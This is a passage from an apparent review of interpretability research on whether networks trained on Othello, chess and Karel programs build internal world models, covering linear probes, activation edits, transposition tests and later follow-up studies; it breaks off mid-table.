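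*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarizes the usual view that the network first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict moves. The paper also looks for individual neurons that follow simple rules about the board. Such rules may explain how the network does both steps without a general method for either.

### Other designs and a shared structure

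One network could have unusual features by accident. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained seven language models on the same two collections of games. The models ranged from GPT-2, a small model of the same general type as Othello-GPT, to Mistral and Qwen2.5, with about seven billion weights each. After training on the full set of random games, every model's top choice was illegal less than 0.1% of the time. Versions without earlier training on human language chose illegal moves between 36% and 74% of the time after training on only 2,000 random games, and about 8% to 16% of the time after 2 million. Earlier training on language often made the results worse. Models of different designs can therefore learn to play legal moves accurately, given a great many games.

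The evidence that all seven models learned the same board is weaker. Yuan and Søgaard looked for a mapping that lined up one model's features with another's. For models trained on random games, the similarity scores ranged from 74% to 93% when the method had matching positions to learn from, and from 73% to 97% when it didn't. But these models had trained on only 20,000 games each, and their top choices were still illegal about a quarter to two fifths of the time. The features also came from the last layer, just before the prediction, where models that make similar predictions may well have similar features whether or not those features include a board. The comparison shows that different designs develop similar features from the same games. Yuan and Søgaard did not edit those features, so we can't tell from their work whether the models use them.

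More recent work has gone back to Othello-GPT to ask how its features for different squares are related. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 separate directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three states. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, built a probe from shared parts instead. It has one list of numbers, *r*, for each square and another, *f*, for each state. These lists stay the same in every game. From the network's current activity, the probe computes a table of numbers, *B*, and then scores how likely square *s* is to be in state *c* as

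*r*ₛᵀ *B* *f*꜀.

Here *B* records which squares go with which states. With 52 numbers per square and two per state, this probe reached 99% accuracy using 57.5% as many adjustable numbers as the ordinary linear probe. When the researchers compressed the linear probe to about the same size with a standard method, its accuracy fell to 85%. The reduction in size therefore comes from how the directions combine squares and states, not just from general redundancy.

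The probe's lists for squares partly reproduced the layout of the board, although nothing in its design specifies which squares are next to each other. For each square, the researchers found the squares with the most similar lists. About 60% of these were neighbours on the board, and most of the others were on the same row, column or diagonal. Some of this pattern could come from the boards that occur in real games and not from the network. To check, the researchers trained the same probe on artificial activity in which each combination of square and state had its own random code. It recovered some of the layout, but much less. Distance along rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar two squares' lists were for Othello-GPT, compared with 24% for the artificial activity.

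Lee and colleagues also used this probe to edit the board by swapping one state for another in *B*. The network's predicted moves then had almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. Edits with the ordinary linear directions worked about as well, and the new probe largely reproduces those directions. The edits therefore confirm that the network uses the directions, and the probe establishes that the directions share a structure. It remains open whether the network makes any use of that structure, and Lee and colleagues explicitly avoid claiming that it stores squares and states separately and then combines them.

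### Chess and the skill of the players

Researchers studied chess in this way before Othello. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021) trained language models on lists of chess moves and tested them with prompts. When each move is written as a starting square and a destination, a researcher can give the model the starting square and check whether it predicts a legal destination for the piece there. This test shows that the model's output depends on the position, but it doesn't show what happens inside the model.

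Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, applied the Othello methods to chess networks trained on human games. Nanda and colleagues had got poor results on the Othello network trained on human games, which left open whether networks encode the board clearly only when trained on random games. Karvonen suspected that there had been too few human games, and used 16 million from the website Lichess, about 120 times as many. Karvonen trained networks with 8 and 16 layers to predict the game record one character at a time. The larger one made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a strong chess program. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn, so it was not replaying games from memory.

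Karvonen labelled each chess piece as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, as Nanda and colleagues had done with Othello discs. Each square had 13 possible states (six kinds of piece for each player, or empty). Linear probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly from the 16-layer network, compared with about 75% from an untrained one. The trained network therefore contains information about the board, although it learned only from human games.

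To test whether the network uses its encoded board, Karvonen found a piece that the network was about to move and subtracted that piece's direction from the network's activity, to simulate removing it from the board. Before the edit, only about 41% of the network's moves were legal on the board without the piece, because the network often moved that piece. After the edit, 92% were legal. This increase alone is weak evidence, because the edit may only have made the network less likely to move the missing piece. Better evidence is that some of the new moves were legal only if the piece was gone, such as moving a queen onto its square. After the edit, 14.6% of moves were illegal on the real board but only 8% were illegal on the altered one, so at least 6.6% of all moves were legal only with the piece gone. The trained network therefore uses its board to some extent, though the edit was cruder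 than those in Othello and also blurred the positions of other pawns.

Human chess games, unlike randomly generated Othello games, also reflect differences in players' skill, which Elo ratings measure. Karvonen trained a linear probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time with the 16-layer network and 69.3% with an untrained one. The game records don't include ratings, but a player's rating helps predict their moves because strong and weak players tend to choose different moves from the same position.

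Karvonen then averaged the network's activity over 2,000 games between strong players, subtracted the average for 2,000 games between weak players, and added the difference to the network's activity during play. From the normal starting position, this raised the 16-layer network's score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 72.3%. Subtracting the difference instead cut the score to 11.9%. The biggest improvement came in games that began with 20 random moves, where the score rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. Karvonen suggests that the network treats random moves as a sign of weak players and so predicts more weak play. The skill probe supports this, since it classed 99.4% of such games as low-skill.

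These edits show that the network uses activity that differs between strong and weak players' games. That activity may not represent only skill, since the games may also differ in their openings and typical positions. A direction taken from the skill probe worked nearly as well, raising the 16-layer network's score to 42.2% after a random start, which makes the skill interpretation more plausible. Either way, training on prediction can produce features for facts about the players as well as the board.

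In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) trained 24 chess networks, some of them on Karvonen's Lichess games, and concluded that in most of them the board that a probe reads has no causal role in predicting moves. In one test, an opponent chose legal moves that made the probe's board as inaccurate as possible. Against networks trained on random games, this opponent provoked fewer illegal moves than one that moved at random. When networks trained on the largest collections did make an illegal move, the probe's board usually showed that the move was illegal, so the correct information was present in the network.

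However, Balogh and Jelasity probed only the last layer, and labelled pieces by colour instead of by whose turn it was. Hazineh and colleagues had already found that editing the board in the last two layers of an Othello network does nothing, even though probes can read it there. Karvonen's successful edits to the 16-layer chess network were in layers 5 to 13. The two sets of chess results are therefore compatible, because a chess network can use its board in the middle layers and still carry an accurate copy in the last layer that has no effect on its next move.

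## Do these models treat the same board as the same, however it was reached?

Probes and edits examine a network's activity at one point in one game, but researchers can also compare games. In Othello, the legal moves depend only on the board and whose turn it is. Two orders of moves that lead to the same position are called a transposition. If a network tracks the board, its predictions should be the same after both orders. After orders that lead to different positions, its predictions should differ at some point as play continues.

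### One board by two routes

Suppose Black opens with C5, White replies with C6 and Black plays D6. The first move turns the disc on D5 black, the second turns it white by trapping it between C6 and E4, and the third turns it black again by trapping it between D4 and D6. If Black instead plays D6 first and C5 third, the disc on D5 changes color in the same way. Both orders leave White with discs on C6 and E4, and Black with discs on C5, D4, D5, D6 and E5. White's only legal replies are C4 and E6, so a network that predicts from the board position should give each a probability of one half after either order.

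A network could pass this test by ignoring the order of the moves. Discs never leave an Othello board, so two orders that reach the same position must use the same squares, and a list of those squares would be enough to match them. That shortcut fails on other pairs. The openings C5, C4, E3, C6 and C5, C6, E3, C4 use the same squares, and each player plays on the same two, but D5 ends up black after the first and white after the second. Black can then play B3 only after the first opening and D6 only after the second. A good test therefore needs some pairs that reach the same position and others that use the same squares but reach different positions.

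### Compression and distinction

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, turned this idea into two measures. They first show that counting legal moves isn't enough. Their example is a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the grid is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one seventh has no information about the grid, but its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions. This flaw would show up only in much longer continuations.

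Their measures therefore use whole continuations. A network accepts a continuation if it gives every move a probability above a threshold, 0.01 in the main tests. To measure compression, the researchers simulated 1,000 random games and picked a board that at least two of them had reached by different routes. They sampled 30 continuations from the network's predictions after one route and checked whether the network also accepted them after the other. A single rejection counts as a failure. The compression score is the average over many boards.

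To measure distinction, they took two different boards from games of the same length. After the openings C5 and D6, for example, White has the same three legal replies: C4, C6 and E6. One more move therefore can't separate the two boards. But C6 followed by D6 is legal only after C5, because in the other game D6 already holds a disc. Let *D* be all the continuations that are legal from the first board but not the second, and let *T* be the ones in *D* that separate the boards only at their last move. Let *A* be all the continuations that the network accepts after the first list of moves but not the second, and let *M* be the ones in *A* that do so only at their last move. Then

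recall = |*T* ∩ *A*| / |*T*|

precision = |*M* ∩ *D*| / |*M*|.

Recall is the share of real differences that the network's predictions reflect. Precision is the share of differences in its predictions that are real.

### Random games and championship games

Vafa and colleagues applied these measures to Li and colleagues' two networks.

| Network | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
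|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Trained on championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Trained on random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The network trained on random games treated almost every pair of routes to the same board alike. The championship network essentially never did.

The zero partly reflects how strict the test is. Thirty continuations to the end of the game contain roughly 1,500 moves, and one mismatch is enough to fail. If each move had a 0.3% chance of falling on different sides of the threshold, about 1% of pairs would pass. This strictness hardly affects a model trained on random games, because it gives legal moves probabilities well above 0.01 and illegal ones probabilities close to zero. Championship players rarely choose bad moves, so a model trained on their games gives many legal moves probabilities near the threshold, where small differences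 can cause a failure. The threshold also mattered in a similar test on taxi routes through Manhattan, where lowering it from 0.01 to one in a million raised one network's compression score from 0.10 to 0.70.

Vafa and colleagues also ran a test that doesn't depend on a threshold. They had each network play out games, but sometimes replaced its chosen move with a random legal one. Without replacements, both networks produced only valid games. When 1% of moves were replaced, 66% of the championship network's games were still valid, and at 10%, only 5% were. The random-game network stayed at 97% or above even when half of its moves were replaced. At a rate of 1%, more than half of 60-move games contain no replacement, so most of the championship network's games that did contain one must have become invalid.

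The two networks have the same design and learned the same game, so what training selects for depends on the data as well as the rules. In championship games, players follow familiar lines, so recent moves are a good guide to the next one even without the board. This is similar to the case where the two-weight network's surface cue is nearly always right. Random play creates far more situations in which only the board gives the right answer.

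But the random-game network also trained on more than 100 times as many games, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference is due to the kind of game and how much to the number. Work on chess suggests the number of games matters a great deal.

### Similar tests on chess

Chess has transpositions too. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games, gives the example of d4, d5, c4 and c4, d5, d4, which put the same pawns on the same squares. But *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that the same arrangement of pieces isn't always the same state, because the right to castle, the right to capture a pawn *en passant* and the history of repeated positions can also affect what is legal. When that project required all of these to match, most apparent transpositions disappeared. A chess network's predictions may therefore correctly differ after two routes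 to the same arrangement of pieces.

Balogh and Jelasity tested their 24 chess networks by leading them into unfamiliar positions. They started games from 1,000 openings and had an opponent always play the legal move that made an illegal reply most probable. On ordinary test games, the networks trained on large collections chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time, but against this opponent a network trained on 10 million random games made an illegal move in 97% of games.

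In chess, random training games had no clear advantage over human games. Against an opponent that moved at random, networks trained on 500,000 random games made an illegal move in 95% of games, compared with 82% for those trained on 500,000 high-quality human games. The figure was 67% with 10 million random games and 11% with 16 million human games from Lichess. Part of the gap between 67% and 11% may arise because a network that plays well beats a random opponent sooner, so it has fewer chances to make an illegal move.

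The Lichess network still depended on familiar positions. When games began with 60 random moves, its failure rate rose from 11% to about 50% against the random opponent, and from just under 40% to 86% against the one that looked for illegal replies. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network hasn't captured the abstract rules of chess. A more cautious reading is that it tracks the board well in the kinds of positions common in its training games, and much less well in others.

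*Tracking World States with Language Models* (Harang, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2025) asked general-purpose language models to work out chess positions, then compared the legal moves in the predicted position with those in the true one. The models lost track of the position over long games. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) instead trains networks to output the complete state after every move. This is a useful test of what a design can learn, but it doesn't show what training on next moves alone produces, because the networks are trained on the state itself.

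### Grouping boards by their legal moves

Harang and colleagues' measure gives a perfect score to a wrong position if it has the same legal moves as the correct one. Othello networks may similarly group together boards that have the same legal moves, instead of tracking the full board.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this by retraining networks. They gave each board a random label, 0 or 1, trained a network a little further on 100 labelled examples, and recorded its answers on other lists of moves. They did this with 100 different sets of labels. If a network generalises by board, two lists that lead to the same board should always get the same answer, and lists that lead to different boards should not consistently get the same one. They used 210 openings made of the same ten moves in different orders, so that a network could not do well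 by ignoring move order.

A network of the same general type as Othello-GPT scored 0.70 out of 1 for treating the same board alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. An untrained network of the same design, with random weights, scored 0.71 and 0.84. Training on Othello games therefore made the network no better at the first task and worse at the second. In four other designs, training improved the first score but lowered the second.

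These results don't necessarily contradict the compression score of 0.98, because the two tests measure different things. A network can make the same predictions for two routes to a board while its internal activity differs between them, for example because it also encodes the last move. New training can then use that difference. Random labels are also an unusual target. A network that encodes each square separately will tend to give the same label to boards that differ by only one disc, which lowers its score for telling boards apart.

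Vafa and colleagues also used tasks with more natural answers, and next-move training helped with these. After further training to predict which colour had more discs, the network was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. The earlier training had evidently produced features useful for describing the board.

To test the grouping idea, the researchers split the pairs of different boards into those with the same legal moves and those with different ones. The network's score for telling boards apart was 0.46 when the legal moves were the same and 0.63 when they differed, and all five designs scored higher when they differed. In another experiment, they trained a network to output the whole board. Even when it got some discs wrong, the legal moves on its board often matched the true ones. These results support the grouping idea, though boards with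 the same legal moves may also have more discs in common, which could explain some of the gap in scores.

Next-token training might reward only this coarser grouping. After either C5 or D6, the best prediction in random games is one third each for C4, C6 and E6, so separating the two boards doesn't reduce the loss on the next move. The difference matters two moves later, but by then the network has the full list of moves again and can work out whether D6 is occupied.

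The compression and distinction tests also can't rule out a network that works out only the set of legal moves, afresh at each turn. Vafa and colleagues proved in 2024 that if a network accepts exactly the legal next moves after every list of moves, it also accepts exactly the legal continuations of any length, so this network would get perfect scores.

The probes provide better evidence against it. Nanda and colleagues' probe read almost every square correctly, including many that don't affect which moves are legal next. If the network computed only the legal moves, we wouldn't expect those squares' colours to be so easy to read.

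*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) offers two explanations for this extra information. One is pre-caching, in which a network computes something now because it will use the result to predict later moves. The other is circuit sharing, in which a computation that helps when a square matters also runs when it doesn't, because the same weights process every move. The paper attributes the bias towards grouping boards by their legal moves to a third influence, the direct effect of each next-move loss.

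If this is right, training pushes the network towards representing both the full board and the coarser grouping. Under circuit sharing, the network encodes a square's colour as a by-product at moments when that colour is irrelevant. But training still selected for the computation that tracks the colour, because it matters at other moments.

Changing the training task should then change the grouping. A network trained to predict several moves at once needs to separate boards that have the same legal moves now but different ones soon after. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) tried this on Manhattan taxi routes and found that predicting several tokens ahead improved compression and made the network's activity more similar after different routes to the same place. The test used street maps, so it is only indirect evidence about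 Othello.

### A board made of partial rules

Some researchers doubt that Othello-GPT has a coherent model of the game because it seems to work out the board with many small, local rules. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* describes one such rule, which earlier researchers found in a single neuron (one of the small units that make up a layer). If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 hold discs, the neuron shifts the network's encoding of B4, C4 and D4 towards the player who moved. The shift is often correct, because a disc on A4 can trap the discs below it. But it is wrong if A4 trapped discs only along the top row, and other parts of the network then have to correct it.

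In that paper, Aditya Singh and colleagues searched for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move, to predict how active the neuron would be. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees' outputs, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

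They also tested whether individual rules work as the trees suggest. A move can be legal because of a diagonal line of discs or, in another game, because of a row. The researchers switched off the neurons that matched one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. The move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 29% of the first set of positions and 9% of the second. For the 48 squares outside the middle of the board, the figures were 34% and 8%. The neurons therefore respond to specific patterns, but in most cases the network had other ways of predicting the move.

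About half of the neurons in that layer don't fit short rules. Singh and colleagues also cite work on more general circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, which their method can't describe. The network may therefore combine local rules with something closer to a general procedure.

Even if the network relied entirely on local rules, it could still track the board. A spreadsheet with a different formula for every square would compute the board if the formulas gave the right colours. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it can't replay a game of up to 60 moves one at a time, as a short program would. It has to process many moves at once, and using many overlapping local checks is a natural way to do that.

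Given this patchwork, gradient descent probably strengthened many separate parts rather than one mechanism for the whole board. Each part was strengthened because it helped get certain squares right in certain situations. Parts that handle common patterns had many more chances to improve than parts that handle rare ones, so we should expect a network like this to track most boards very well but make mistakes in unusual positions.

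### Illegal moves late in the game

The random-game network makes more mistakes in some parts of the game than in others. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured the total probability the network gave to illegal moves at each turn, averaged over 1,000 games. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% at move 58.

The 7.1% is a total that includes many moves to which the network gives a low probability, so it isn't the share of top choices that were illegal at that point. In Garg's test of the same network, 34 of 58,992 top choices were illegal. Top choices were legal less often after a pass, when a player has no legal move and the opponent plays again, but 98.67% of them still were. The list of moves doesn't mark passes, so the network has to work out from the board whose turn it is. Passes are more common near the end of a game, which may explain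 part of the rise.

Cao and colleagues also looked for signs of illegal moves in the network's activity. They divided illegal moves into three kinds: moves onto an occupied square, moves that trap nothing, and moves that would have been legal for the other player. Linear probes could separate legal moves from illegal ones and tell the three kinds apart.

A second method needed no labelled examples. It measured how far the network's activity shifted from one move to the next, compared with normal games. Given a random illegal move and a random legal one, it scored the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, where guessing would get 50%. When the illegal move was one that trapped nothing, the figure was about 76%. Breaking the activity down into simpler features before applying the method raised the overall figure to about 75%. These results are correlations, and Cao and colleagues leave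 it to future work to test whether changing the activity would make the network play illegal moves.

The training games contained no illegal moves, so gradient descent can't have strengthened any weight for helping to detect them. Any difference between legal and illegal moves in the network's activity must be a side effect of features that training strengthened for other reasons, just as a heart's thumping is a side effect of pumping blood. A probe can therefore reliably find a property in a network's activity even though training never selected for tracking it.

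## What do models trained on programs encode about the programs' execution?

A probe might compute part of its answer itself instead of reading it from the model. This problem turned out to be minor for Othello, but it is more serious for computer programs. A program's text determines what happens when it runs, so a probe given only the text might learn to run the program. Jin and Rinard (2024) devised a control for this in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*.

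### A robot on a grid

Jin and Rinard's programs control Karel, a robot from a 1970s teaching language. Karel moves around an 8×8 grid containing obstacles and markers. The programs use five operations: `move` takes the robot one square forward unless an obstacle is in the way, `turnRight` and `turnLeft` turn it 90 degrees, and `putMarker` and `pickMarker` add or remove a marker on its square. The programs have no loops or conditions, so each operation produces exactly one new state.

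The researchers generated 500,000 random programs of 6 to 10 operations and ran each one on five random grids. Each training text lists the five starting grids and the five resulting grids square by square, followed by the program. The text therefore gives the robot's position before the first operation and after the last, but not in between.

They trained a network with 350 million weights to predict the next token of this text. They gave it 10,000 new sets of before-and-after grids and had it write a program for each set. A program was correct if it turned all five starting grids in its set into the right final grids. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs were correct.

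Tracking the robot should help with this task, since the right next operation depends on where the robot is and where it has to end up. But Karel's starting and final states appear in the training text, unlike the board in Othello.

### Three phases of training

For the first half of training, the network produced repetitive programs, and only about 10% were correct. At one point it produced the same nine `pickMarker` operations for every request. In the third quarter its programs became much more varied, but accuracy rose only to 25%. In the last quarter the variety hardly changed, but accuracy rose to over 90%. Jin and Rinard call these phases babbling, syntax acquisition and semantics acquisition.

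Every 4,000 steps, they recorded the network's activity as it wrote programs and averaged it across the layers. They also ran the unfinished programs to find the true states. They then used probes to predict three facts from the activity: the robot's direction, its position relative to its start, and whether it faced an obstacle. Each accuracy figure below is the geometric mean of the accuracies for these three facts (the cube root of their product). The "current" state is the state after the operation the network is about to write.

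Over the second half of training, probe accuracy rose along with the share of correct programs. A straight-line fit between the two explained 90% of the variation for a linear probe, 89% for a probe with one extra layer and 82% for a probe with two. Two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if neither depends on the other, so this correlation can't show that the encoded states made the programs correct.

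The activity also carried some information about operations that the network had not yet written. The two-layer probe predicted the state two steps ahead with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 75.6% for guessing that the true current state would stay the same. One step ahead, the probe scored 79.2% and the guess 83.9%, so the evidence that the network encodes later states is modest.

### A record of the tokens

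Another possible explanation for these results is that the network stores only the starting grids and a list of the operations so far, and that the probe, which is trained on the true states, learns to execute that list. Jin and Rinard call this the syntactic record hypothesis.

To test it, they kept the programs and the recorded activity but changed what the operations mean. Under the "flipped" meanings, `turnRight` turns the robot left and `turnLeft` turns it right. Under the "adversarial" meanings, `move` and `putMarker` turn it left, `turnLeft` and `pickMarker` turn it right, and `turnRight` moves it forward. Here is a short program under all three sets of meanings, for a robot that starts facing north with no obstacles nearby:

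| Operation | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| `move` | 1 north, facing north | 1 north, facing north | at start, facing west |
| `turnRight` | 1 north, facing east | 1 north, facing west | 1 west, facing west |
| `putMarker` | 1 north, facing east | 1 north, facing west | 1 west, facing south |
| `move` | 1 north and 1 east, facing east | 1 north and 1 west, facing west | 1 west, facing east |

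The researchers computed the new states for every program and trained new probes to predict them from the original activity. If the activity holds only a list of operations, a probe should learn one set of meanings about as easily as another. If it encodes the robot's actual states, a new probe has to translate those states into the new ones, so its accuracy should fall.

A more common control, retraining the probe on randomly shuffled labels, would not test whether the probe is computing the states itself. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026), for example, uses this control. A probe that executes a list of operations would do well on the true labels and badly on the shuffled ones, because no rule connects the shuffled labels to the list. It would therefore pass the check even if the network had encoded no states.

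These were the accuracies for the current state at the end of training:

| Probe | Original | Flipped | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the original meanings. Jin and Rinard conclude that the network's activity holds more than a record of the tokens.

### How strong is this evidence?

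The drop under the flipped meanings is only 1.7 points for the two-layer probe. This barely distinguishes the two explanations, because we would expect little drop under either. If the network encodes the original states, a strong probe can learn to reflect them, since the flipped path is usually a mirror image of the original one, as in the table. If the network only records the tokens, there would also be little or no drop.

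The adversarial meanings produce a larger drop, but they also make the probe's task harder. `putMarker` and `pickMarker` originally don't change the robot's position or direction, but under the adversarial meanings they turn the robot. A probe that executed a list of operations would have to track more turns and would probably make more mistakes. Jin and Rinard raised this objection themselves in a second paper, *Latent Causal Probing* (2024).

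They also pointed out that the final grids in the prompt come from running programs under the original meanings. When the network writes a correct program, the robot's last state is already in the prompt. A network that stored the prompt and a list of operations would therefore give the original probe information that the other probes lacked.

In one experiment in the first paper, Jin and Rinard replaced the final grids with empty ones and gave the network the programs instead of having it write them. The two-layer probe then read the state before the upcoming operation with 82.5% accuracy under the original meanings, 82.4% under the flipped ones and 77.7% under the adversarial ones. The original meanings' advantage over the flipped ones had almost disappeared, although the network's activity may have been unusual because it had never trained on prompts like these.

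Another possibility is that the network remembers states from its training text. Every training program had at least six operations, so no training text shows a final grid reached in five or fewer. Probes could still read states at those early steps. The two-layer probe, for example, got the robot's position right 74.9% of the time after five operations. But the linear probe's accuracy for direction rose from 51.5% after five operations to 59.9% after six, where remembered examples could start to help. Jin and Rinard accept that the network does some recall as well as tracking states.

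None of these experiments tests whether the network uses the states. Changing the meanings alters the labels that the probe learns but leaves the network's activity and its programs unchanged. A test equivalent to the Othello edits would change the robot's encoded direction from north to east halfway through a program, then check whether the remaining operations take a robot facing east to its target.

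### Changing the meanings during training

In a fairer comparison in the second paper, Jin and Rinard gave the model random programs, replaced the final grids with copies of the starting ones, and exchanged meanings only among `move`, `turnRight` and `turnLeft`. For states after 6 to 10 operations, probes for the original meanings were more accurate than probes for the exchanged ones, by about 12 points (one-layer) and 15 points (two-layer). For shorter and longer programs, whose states never appear as final grids in training, the advantage was about 4 and 7 points. The network's activity therefore corresponds better to the original states than to the altered ones, though the difference is much smaller for states of a kind that the training text never shows.

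We could find out what training selected for by changing what the operations mean before training. The programs would be the same random lists of operations, but the final grids would come from running them under the new meanings. If the encoded states also changed, the lists alone could not explain the change.

Jin and Rinard define this contrast formally and then argue that they can avoid the cost of retraining. Let A(T, P) be the accuracy of a probe for states under meanings P, when the network has trained on programs run under meanings T. Write O for the original meanings and S for a version that swaps `move` and `turnLeft`. Their probing experiment measures

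A(O, O) − A(O, S),

whereas the retraining experiment would measure

A(O, O) − A(S, O).

If we rename the retrained network's two swapped operations throughout, so that every `move` becomes `turnLeft` and vice versa, its training text becomes ordinary Karel text and its probe becomes a probe for the swapped states. The programs are random, so renaming changes nothing else. A(S, O) should therefore equal A(O, S) on average, and the two experiments should give the same result.

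Jin and Rinard tried this swap and got nearly the same results as in the fairer comparison. We can therefore expect a network trained under the swapped meanings to encode the original states noticeably less well. This is better evidence about selection than the first paper gives, because it concerns the effect of the training data. When they swapped `turnLeft` and `turnRight` instead, the differences were close to zero, as we'd expect from mirror images.

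Actual retraining would be most informative when the new meanings do more than rename the operations. Under the adversarial meanings, for example, no operation places a marker and two turn the robot left, so the symmetry argument doesn't apply. Researchers could train a network on programs with these meanings and test whether it encodes the adversarial states as well as the first network encodes the original ones. They would still need edits to show that the encoded states help the network write correct programs. Even then, the experiment couldn't show whether training selected for tracking the states or the function that computes them, because new meanings change both.

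### Networks that follow variables

Later work has supplied edits for a different kind of program. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a network from scratch on programs with 16 assignments and a final question. For example, the question might be the value of `z` in a program that contains the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q` among many irrelevant ones. Finding the answer, 8, takes three steps. The trained network was right more than 99.9% of the time on new programs.

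To see how the network did this, the researchers copied parts of its activity on one program into its activity on another. When they replaced the part that encoded a number, the network gave the answer that fitted the new number 92% of the time. When they replaced the part that encoded a variable's name, it gave the answer that fitted the new name 87% of the time. The network therefore uses these encoded values and names to produce its answers.

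Yet the best linear probe recovered the program's complete state, meaning the value of every variable after each line, only 9% of the time. It got 31% of assigned variables right. These results may not mean the information is absent, since linear probes also failed in the Othello experiments until researchers found the right labels. But Wu and colleagues' explanation, that the network follows only the chain of assignments it needs, is plausible.

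This would also fit what training rewards. Only one variable matters to the answer in these programs, and the network can look back at the earlier lines once it knows which one, so keeping a full table of values would probably do little to reduce the loss. An Othello network, by contrast, has to predict the next move throughout the game, and the discs that matter change with every move.

The network also kept a shortcut from early in training. Long chains often begin with a number on the first line, so it tended to answer with that number, which helped bring its accuracy to 56%. It later learned to follow chains but kept using the shortcut when the answer was on the first line. Its accuracy on those programs fell sharply when the researchers made them much shorter or longer than the training programs. Both methods lowered the loss, so training selected for both, as it did in the two-weight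 network.

Webb and Ramapuram (2026), in *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation*, trained a network on short arithmetic programs for a simple virtual machine. The programs compute two numbers and compare them, but neither number appears in the program text. A linear probe recovered information about both numbers from the network's activity, even after the comparison had erased them from the machine's memory. The network can therefore encode past states of the machine as well as the current one. They did not test the probe on alternative meanings of the programs or edit the network's activity, so it is unclear how much the probe itself contributed to the result and whether the network uses the numbers.

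### When the text spells out the states

Other recent models train on execution traces, which are records of what happens as a program runs. The best known is Code World Model (CWM), which has 32 billion weights. According to *Towards a Neural Debugger for Python* (2026), CWM's training included traces of more than 120 million Python functions. A trace lists the values of the program's variables after each line of code.

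Models trained on execution traces can predict program states very accurately. *CWM* (2025) reports that more than 96% of the states and lines of code in its model's predicted traces were exactly right. In *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025), a general-purpose model not trained on traces correctly predicted the full state after the next line 10.6% of the time. Models trained on them did so between 86% and 99% of the time, depending on the format.

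These figures provide little evidence about the network's hidden states, because the training text contains the answers. The loss trains the network directly to write the right values, and each new state depends only on the next line of code and the previous state, which is already in the text. *Debugging code world models* (Rahmani, 2026) tested CWM on programs that repeatedly shuffle the values of five variables. CWM's accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps, mainly because it miscopied the commands. When Rahmani supplied the correct commands, CWM was still 90% accurate after 128 steps. Rahmani attributes this accuracy to the complete state that appears in the text after every command.

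Traces that show the state less often are a better test of internal tracking. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) used programs that print their variables only occasionally. Transformers, the type of network used in all the experiments above, failed to keep track of the values, but some recurrent networks, which update a running memory one token at a time, succeeded. So a model can be excellent at writing out states and still be unable to track them internally for long.

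Even when the text contains the states, a network may turn them into an internal representation that it computes with. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, further trained language models with 7 billion weights to follow a sequence of moves and write the state after each one. One bit of the state depends on the order of the moves, and the rest depends only on which moves have occurred. The researchers left the written bit unchanged but altered the network's activity at that point in the text to match the opposite value.

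The model then computed the next state from the edited bit in 80% of cases under one set of rules and 91% under another. Similar edits in unrelated directions had this effect about 2% of the time. When the researchers kept the edit but changed the next move, the prediction changed to match the new move. The edit had therefore changed a state that the model went on to update, rather than pushing the model towards a particular answer.

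The Karel experiments lack this kind of evidence, because nobody has yet shown by editing the intermediate states in Jin and Rinard's network that the network uses them. But Shih and colleagues trained their models to write every intermediate state, which directly rewarded getting each one right, whereas Jin and Rinard's network had to infer the states without being given any.

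## What happens when the same moves fit different boards, or different tokens the same board?

Jin and Rinard computed their probes' labels with altered meanings for Karel's operations but did not retrain the network. A more direct test changes the rules behind the training text, so that the same tokens correspond to a different world state. Aviral Chawla, Galen Hall and Juniper Lovato did this for Othello in *MetaOthello*, the closest existing experiment to a test of what training selects for. They trained networks on two games at once, and many sequences of moves were legal in both games but led to different boards.

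### Five moves and two boards

A game in their framework consists of a starting board, a rule for which moves are legal, and a rule for how a move changes the board. They compare ordinary Othello, which they call "Classic", with two variants.

| Game | Starting board | A move is legal if it | Trapped discs |
|---|---|---|---|
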